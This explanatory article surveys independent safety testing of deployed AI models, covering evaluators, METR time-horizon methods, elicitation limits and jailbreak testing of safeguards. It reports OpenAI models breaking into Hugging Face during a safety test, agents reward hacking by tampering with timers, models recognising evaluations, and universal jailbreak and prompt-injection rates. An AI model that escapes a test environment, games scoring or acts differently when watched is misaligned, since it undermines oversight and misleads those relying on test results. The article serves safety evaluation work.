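# Independent safety testing of deployed AI models and how it can expand as capabilities grow

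## What independent testing of a deployed model is and who does it

Independent safety testing of AI models is the examination of a model by an organisation that the model's developer neither owns nor governs. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and, as "agents", operate a computer on a user's behalf. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models and also test their own. Outside testers, or evaluators, check or extend that work. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued for outside testing in 2023 when he said that AI companies cannot "mark their own homework". The companies accept this argument, at least in principle. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots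 and self-confirmation as a reason for using outside testers.

### What counts as a deployed model

A deployed model is one that people outside the developer can use, together with the filters, instructions and tools that come with it. When someone types a question into a chat product, the developer's standing instructions usually go in ahead of it, filters may block the question or the answer, and the model may be able to browse the web or run code. Testing the bare model, meaning the trained network by itself, can therefore give different results from testing the product. The bare model fails tasks that the product completes with tools, and it may produce material that the product's filters would block.

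Outside testers who work before a release often receive a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved during development. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the UK government's testers received an early checkpoint from Anthropic in September 2025, and that the evaluator Apollo Research also tested a pre-release checkpoint. Both sent summaries of their initial findings to Anthropic, which compared them with its own investigations of the checkpoints and the final versions. The comparison is needed because development continues after a checkpoint is saved, so behaviours can appear or fade before the final version.

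Some models are used only by the developer's own staff, for months or permanently. They fall outside the definition but can still cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) cited the breach as evidence that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Companies have begun to let a few evaluators work internally, though OpenAI's pilot looks much narrower than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

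Two of Anthropic's products show how much the safeguards and access rules around a model matter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version calls them "two configurations". Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and organisations must apply to use it, for instance for defensive cybersecurity or biomedical research. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it automatically passed certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

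Suppose a tester asks both products to write a working attack on a piece of software, and counts a refusal or a useless answer as a pass. Fable 5 should pass, because the request goes to a model that lacks the skill. Mythos 5 may well write the attack, and so fail the test. Both results are accurate for the products. But the Fable result would be badly misleading as a measure of the underlying model's hacking ability, because another model produced the answer.

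### What testers want to know, and how far in they can see

Capability is what a model can do. Testers measure it by setting tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or planning a laboratory procedure, and trying to get the best performance they can from the model. This effort, called elicitation, may involve better prompts, extra tools, repeated attempts or further training. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able, and therefore safer, than it is.

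Propensity is what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. It might deceive the user, cheat on a task, or sandbag, which means hiding its ability because it has detected a test. A capable model with bad tendencies can do harm without a malicious user, so propensity matters more for agents than for chatbots.

Finally, testers check whether the safeguards work. A safeguard is anything the developer adds to prevent harmful use or behaviour, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filters, and account monitoring. Testers attack safeguards much as a malicious user would, for example by rewording a forbidden request or by pressing the model over a long conversation until it stops refusing.

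Developers tend to test a model's capabilities first and its safeguards second. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes a two-stage process. The developer tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and tests whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither stage is devoted to propensity, although the Forum mentions outside work on "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

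Which version of a model testers need depends on what they are testing. To measure capabilities, they would ideally have a helpful-only model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals hide what the model can do. To test safeguards, they need the version that users get. OpenAI gave its outside cybersecurity and biology testers versions of its models with and without these safeguards.

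Testers also differ in how much access they have to the model. Black-box access lets them only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals or controls, such as seeing the probabilities the model gives to possible next words or fine-tuning the model (training it further) on their own data. White-box access lets them fully inspect and alter the model's internal states, though the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) may stay on the developer's servers.

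Anyone with an account has black-box access to a deployed model, so an evaluator can begin without asking for special access. Developers can also give evaluators black-box access to versions that aren't public. In early 2024, for example, Google DeepMind gave outside groups black-box access to a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and let them turn the safety filters down or off.

### Who does the testing

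Small non-profits do much of the best-known work, and most of them specialise. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in Berkeley, California, studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own, particularly in software and AI research. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. The list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows that it has evaluated models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026, and did some of this work with the developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments and given it access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of a model.

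Apollo Research, which TIME has described as an AI safety non-profit, focuses on scheming and deception. SecureBio works on biological risk, and OpenAI cited its Virology Capabilities Test, among other outside benchmarks, when describing the assessment of GPT-5. Transluce studies model behaviour. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 Transluce experiment that kept the tasks the same and varied the apparent user. The model's behaviour changed with the user, though the average effect was small.

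Governments have testers too. The UK AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, looks mainly at security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It also publishes Inspect, free software that other organisations can use to run standardised tests.

Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until October 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre evaluates models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and examines foreign systems for vulnerabilities and hidden malicious behaviour. The two institutes sometimes work together, as on the assessment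 they published in July 2026 of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how often models could turn a known software vulnerability into a complete attack.

The American centre is small and its position is unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The story also reported that the centre no longer publishes its research. That seems too broad, because NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. The complaint from Congress in August concerned only the centre's reports on how safely particular systems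 performed.

Academics are involved in several ways. Some belong to evaluation organisations. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, leads Transluce. Others audit companies directly. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, and he argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents. University groups also took part in the outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which covered harms to society as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

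Commercial testers sell evaluations or build the tests that others run. Irregular, a security company, assessed GPT-5. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported in October that Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, had worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that a client had asked the company for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark.

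The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. Demand is still likely to rise, partly because Illinois will require independent audits of the largest developers from 2028 (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

### History, 2023 to 2025

GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model to go through independent evaluations of this kind. Early in 2023 ARC Evals, then a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested a version of it before release, and later tested Anthropic's Claude 2. That November, around an international summit at Bletchley Park, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute for the same sort of work. In December ARC Evals became a separate organisation and took the name METR.

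Despite the announcements, many companies had still not shared unreleased models with the institutes in April 2024. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules. At a second summit, in Seoul that May, leading developers signed voluntary safety commitments. These said that companies should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", which left each company to judge what was appropriate.

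Critics complained in 2024 that the companies were barely using outside evaluators. They noted that METR appeared to have had no special access to an unreleased model since Claude 2. At first they could find only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before release, a limited arrangement between Google DeepMind and the British institute. They later added the Gemini 1.5 Pro tests. They also objected to companies treating red-teaming as a substitute for outside evaluation. In a typical red-teaming exercise, by their rough estimate, several experts each spend about ten hours trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, whereas an evaluation organisation may spend 10,000 hours building its tests. The critics relied on public information, so they could have missed private arrangements, but at least one specialist group's experience fit their complaint, as a SecureBio staff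 member was publicly asking for pre-release access that year.

By November 2025, OpenAI described a much fuller testing programme. Some outside organisations ran their own evaluations on early checkpoints, and several could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Others reviewed OpenAI's methods. For example, OpenAI had trained versions of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat this experiment, so reviewers spent several weeks examining its methods and results, and their comments changed the final procedure. OpenAI also invited biology specialists to test their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much it would help a novice.

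This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives more detail on the forms of testing than on how often a finding delayed or changed a release. According to the account, testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay all of them regardless of their results, and some decline. In one of the sample agreements, the confidentiality duty does not cover non-commercial research on a version that is already generally available. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that by the autumn of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators.

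### Why growing capability puts pressure on testing

Tests cover only the uses that testers thought to examine, and a more capable model has more uses. Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI told Axios that many people now encounter AI through a bank, social media platform or news organisation that has built a model into its own service. Each service may add its own instructions, tools and filters. A model in five products, with two sets of tools and ten languages, has a hundred possible settings, and each may need to be tested for several risks. Test coverage, the share of relevant risks, versions, settings and uses that tests have examined, can therefore fall even as the amount of testing rises.

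Test tasks have also grown longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes 50% of the time. METR currently estimates a time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons above sixteen hours. New tasks are slow to make, partly because testers need to know how long skilled people take to complete them. Short tests become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them or put an upper limit on their ability.

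Tests become riskier as agents gain autonomy, because testers have to give an agent some real freedom to find out what it will do with it. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began inside a safety test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that capable models also increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. When they do, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

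Releases are also coming faster. Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days with a model before launch instead of weeks. Testing after release removes that deadline, but a newer version can still come out before the testing is finished. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 at the start of September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A three-month study begun the day Fable 5 came out would have ended after the release of Fable 5.1.

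## Capability tests through ordinary product access

An outsider with a paid account can start testing a model on the day it comes out. Testers normally use the API, which lets their own software send requests to the model, because chat windows are too slow for this work. They choose tasks, build the software that lets the model act, try to get its best performance, repeat the attempts, score them, and estimate how much chance could have affected the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one version of this procedure, which METR has used on more than 30 models.

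### Running a test

The tasks must be ones that a program can mark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the model identifies which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. In a 56-minute task, it works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it. In an eight-hour task, it speeds up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing code for graphics processors. METR keeps some tasks private because a model trained on a task might remember the answer.

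A model on its own only produces text. To let it act, the tester wraps it in a scaffold, software that carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step until it finishes or runs out of budget. METR chooses from several scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The choice of scaffold can change the score. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models on the same tasks under two sets of testing software, METR's own Vivaria and the British institute's Inspect. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, apparently because its scaffold suited them. The estimated horizon for o3 was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect.

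METR first tries the model on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to ability, such as a model repeatedly writing commands in a form the scaffold cannot read. It then scores the model on a larger, separate set, because adjusting the set-up on the scored tasks would tune it to those tasks and inflate the result.

Models don't respond the same way every time, so METR runs each task six times. But repeated runs of a task often give the same result. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs of one task are therefore much weaker evidence about a model than one run of each of six different tasks.

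The scoring program then marks each run, and METR checks the marks. Agents sometimes "reward hack", meaning that they earn marks without doing the task, perhaps by tampering with the timer that measures how fast their program runs. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual review, and several people examine the suspicious ones before anyone changes a score. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. About a thousand runs should in theory take a day, but with crashes, faulty tasks and reviews, the process takes at least one or two weeks.

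Kwa and colleagues calculated the margin of error using a method called the bootstrap. A computer creates a new version of the test by randomly drawing families of related tasks from the original, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks. It recalculates the result and repeats the process 10,000 times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole families accounts for a model's tendency to pass or fail related tasks together.

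### METR's time horizon

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. METR therefore measures every task by how long it takes people to complete. Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt the tasks under much the same conditions as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so successes of two hours and eight hours give a task length of four hours, not the arithmetic mean of five.

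It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If a task takes people t hours, the model's chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

The fitting procedure finds the values of h and b that best match each model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

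Suppose h is 4 hours and b is 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than four hours, so the exponent is −1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.30), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance falls to about 23%. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one. The natural logarithm of four is 1.39, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The 80% horizon is therefore four hours halved 2.31 times, or about 48 minutes.

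The 80% horizon in this example is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so the example is realistic. The same curve would give a 99% horizon of 71 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because estimating them would need many more very short tasks, and partly because a few broken tasks could badly distort the estimate.

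The four hours in a four-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's human testers start each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of what an experienced employee does in four hours. When Kwa and colleagues tested some real changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

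The human times are probably the weakest part of the method. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's value instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the best models' horizon changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that affects all the models in the same way shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

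Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, also questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from data on 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their version predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's. They don't dispute the exponential growth, which doesn't depend on any assumption about release dates.

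The measured rate of that growth depends on the tasks used. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. It prefers the new suite, but readers comparing two published horizons should check that both come from the same suite.

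### When models outgrow the tasks

Fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. Suppose a suite's longest tasks take people 16 hours and a model passes 18 of 20 attempts at them. With b fixed at 0.6, a 90% success rate at 16 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 200 hours. One more pass would raise that to about 480 hours. If the model passes all 20, these tasks put no upper limit on the horizon. The shorter tasks can't help much, because the model passes nearly all of them too. A single lucky run or badly written task can then change the estimate more than a real difference between two models would.

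METR's published figures moved partly in this direction in early 2026. The first four rows below come from METR's January release, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a member of METR's staff.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
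| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

Of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite had few very long tasks, and many of their human times were guesses. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite.

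Small choices in the analysis also begin to affect the results. In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less (METR, 2026). The January rows in the table predate this correction. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with the 16-hour limit on reliable measurements. It also cautions against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were missing from it.

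The obvious remedy is longer tasks, and METR added some in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, which come from tests of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. A work week is well past the old 16-hour limit. The update also covered work that is hard to mark automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws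 on MIT Technology Review.

Longer tasks won't make clear what a very long time horizon means. METR's tasks were self-contained and involved no interaction with a person, but people rarely work alone for months. METR (2026) asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model could replace a person on a three-year project given the same feedback from a manager, or that it could do the person's job completely independently. METR says there is no right answer because its tasks include no such feedback.

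### Outside results on released models in 2026

In April 2026 CAISI, as the American government's testing centre was then called, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. CAISI combined results from a suite of benchmarks into one measure of capability and used it to compare the best publicly released Chinese and American models over time. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. A lag in months is easier to understand than a difference in scores, but because it averages over many skills, it could hide a much smaller gap in a dangerous one.

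These testers have examined cybersecurity skills most closely. In July, the British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3 on tests including ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known vulnerabilities into complete attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). NIST published the results with 95% confidence intervals, and a 44-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

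By December, UK AISI had tested models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The new ranges have stronger defences than earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October and whose weights became public in November, performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June. That puts it four or five months behind, consistent with the institute's July estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in offensive cyber skills. Neither model completed the hardest range, so the tests can still measure more capable models.

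Testers can also avoid saturation by measuring how much a model helps a person. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task has no pass mark, it can keep revealing differences between models for as long as the script can still get faster. But the experiment used only one task, on which progress is easy to measure.

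Results look less impressive on ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own operations. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores of any models on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

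*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) takes this objection further by comparing benchmark-based horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark figures were Naam's estimates rather than METR measurements, and converting models' scores on Epoch's index into METR's units adds its own error. Much of the gap may also come from differences in whose working time is counted. METR found a 5- to 18-fold difference between the time newcomers and experienced staff need, which would explain much of the 33-fold gap if METR counts newcomers' hours and the companies count those of experienced staff.

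Even so, Naam has a point about selection. Benchmarks favour tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models are better at those. METR itself found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on the scoring program. This gives employers a reason to discount the horizons heavily, but it is less reassuring for someone worried about cyberattacks, because a computer can check whether an attack works.

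### Why a score is usually a lower bound

Passing a test fairly shows that a model can do the task. When a model fails, a tester with ordinary product access often can't tell whether it lacked the ability or something else prevented it from succeeding.

Safeguards are the clearest obstacle. Suppose a model could solve 90% of a set of hacking tasks, but its filters block a fifth of them regardless of difficulty. The tester will record 72%. If the filters mostly catch the hardest and most dangerous tasks, as intended, the score will be lowest where the ability matters most. A tester can count refusals separately, but a model may also give a vague or incomplete answer instead of openly refusing, which looks like a lack of ability. Testers who have a helpful-only model avoid most of this problem.

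Weak elicitation has a similar effect. METR found a modest difference between two scaffolds, but it has years of practice, and a group testing its first agent could easily do worse. The group might cut the model off before it finishes, or give it a tool that it handles badly. New models make this harder because they may need a different scaffold from the last one. The developer usually has a head start because it built the model and its tools together. A determined criminal with months to spend might also find a better set-up than a tester with two weeks.

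Limits on use matter most when an attacker needs to succeed only once. Companies cap how many requests an account can make in a given time, and a tester's budget limits attempts further. If an attack works on 10% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail. Ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 50 give over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, as the GPT-5 results above show. There are also some tasks the model cannot do however often it tries, and a tester needs many attempts to distinguish these from tasks it can do but rarely completes.

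Other errors raise the score, such as a reward hack that nobody notices or a task whose solution was in the training data. The lower bound also applies only to tasks of the kind in the test. Epoch's findings suggest that a model can score very well on benchmarks and still disappoint when given an employee's work. A careful tester would therefore say something like "this model can write working attacks for at least 32% of these vulnerabilities", without concluding that it can't write attacks for the rest or that it could run a whole criminal operation.

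### When the product changes during the test

A tester who uses a public interface cannot control which version of the system they are testing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that companies constantly adjust their models and the software around them, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when one no longer holds.

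A change in the middle of a test is worse, because the result may not be accurate for any version of the product. For example, a company might update the model without announcing it halfway through a two-week test of 1,000 runs, raising the success rate from 60% to 70%. The tester would then report 65%, which is wrong for both versions. Repeating some of the tasks at the end would be a sensible check, but it takes many runs. If the model hadn't changed, 50 runs at the start and 50 at the end would still show a gap of ten points or more about a third of the time by chance. With 500 at each end, chance would be very unlikely to produce such a gap.

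The company may also send some requests to a different model. Anthropic did this openly with Fable 5, and a tester who didn't know would have recorded two models' results under one name. If the interface reports which model answered, the tester can save that label with every run. The label doesn't prove what was tested, since it comes from the company and the system prompt or filter can change while the name stays the same.

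Open-weight models avoid some of these problems. A tester with enough computing power can download the weights, keep a fixed copy, remove the safeguards and make as many attempts as the hardware allows. Many testers instead rent access from a hosting company, and hosts can make mistakes. METR looks for a stable provider that runs the model correctly, since a faulty installation would make a capable model look weak.

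Companies eventually stop offering older models, which makes it hard to check a result or extend a trend. When Kwa and colleagues set out to measure GPT-3, OpenAI no longer offered the original, so they tested a substitute that the company advertised as equivalent. In January 2026 METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier horizons, partly because some of the models were no longer available. Two others, a version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, are in the new series only because METR had run the new tasks on them before OpenAI withdrew them.

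## Tests of safeguards and behaviour in released products

In a safeguard test, testers record how hard it is to get past a model's refusals, which are an obstacle in capability tests. Behavioural tests usually involve no malicious user. They examine, for example, how a chatbot treats a person in distress or what an agent does when something blocks its work.

### What counts as a breach

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. One harmful answer is weak evidence of danger, because building a weapon or running a serious cyberattack would take many answers. Testers therefore look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests to the same model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk, Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared them to a recipe that someone can use repeatedly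 to get accurate, harmful information.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) counts an attack as a breach only if the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research non-profit FAR.AI, calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. This cut-off separates an attack that works on 31 of 40 requests from one that works on 29, though an attacker might hardly notice the difference. A breach by either standard doesn't prove real danger, because a novice may be unable to use the answers.

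Companies and outsiders also disagree about what a safeguard is supposed to stop. Soon after Fable 5 came out, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Settling such a dispute requires a list of what the filters should block. Anthropic later published one for cybersecurity, with a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. For biology, the research organisation GovAI found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models (*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*).

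### How much effort a breach takes

By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Finding one therefore couldn't distinguish a strong safeguard from a weak one, so the institute also recorded how long its experts took. Its best-known comparison tested safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

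That comparison shows what a well-resourced company can achieve on the subject it defends hardest, not a trend across the industry. AISI found that some very recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. Davies gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and said open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not much harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the rest mostly to how much work companies put into their defences.

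The institute's 2026 results concern cyberattacks. Its red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The model was probably GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. GPT-5.6 launched in July. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's safety report by Penligent, a security vendor. The testers had extensive grey-box access, which an ordinary attacker would lack.

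FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four released models under identical conditions and calculated how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, one that worked in every domain cost $58 to find, and one for hacking alone cost $24. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

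FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round. Both results can be correct, because whether a test finds a jailbreak depends partly on the tester's skill, effort and access. FAR.AI's headline prices assume a low-effort attacker, and it held some attacks back. AISI had specialists, more access and pre-launch versions, and OpenAI may have since fixed some of the weaknesses in those versions.

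The effort needed to find a jailbreak is also hard to translate into risk. Seven hours might put off an impulsive individual, but it is little time for a state or a criminal group. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can pass it on, so the next attacker needs almost no effort until the company fixes it. But a company may notice and ban a real attacker who sends thousands of suspicious requests, a risk that an invited tester doesn't face. Automation could also make expert hours a less meaningful measure. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

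The newest safeguards seem stronger. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside company, Gray Swan, tested the models against prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model.

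### Telling the developer

Testers who work with a company send it their findings privately. If they report a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, changes its safeguards and tests them again. OpenAI describes these steps for GPT-5.6, and it checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. AISI's red team works in much the same way, and companies report back to it on their fixes.

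Researchers without such a relationship have fewer options. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, a researcher must first be accepted into a private programme and agree to confidentiality. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then called xAI) evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

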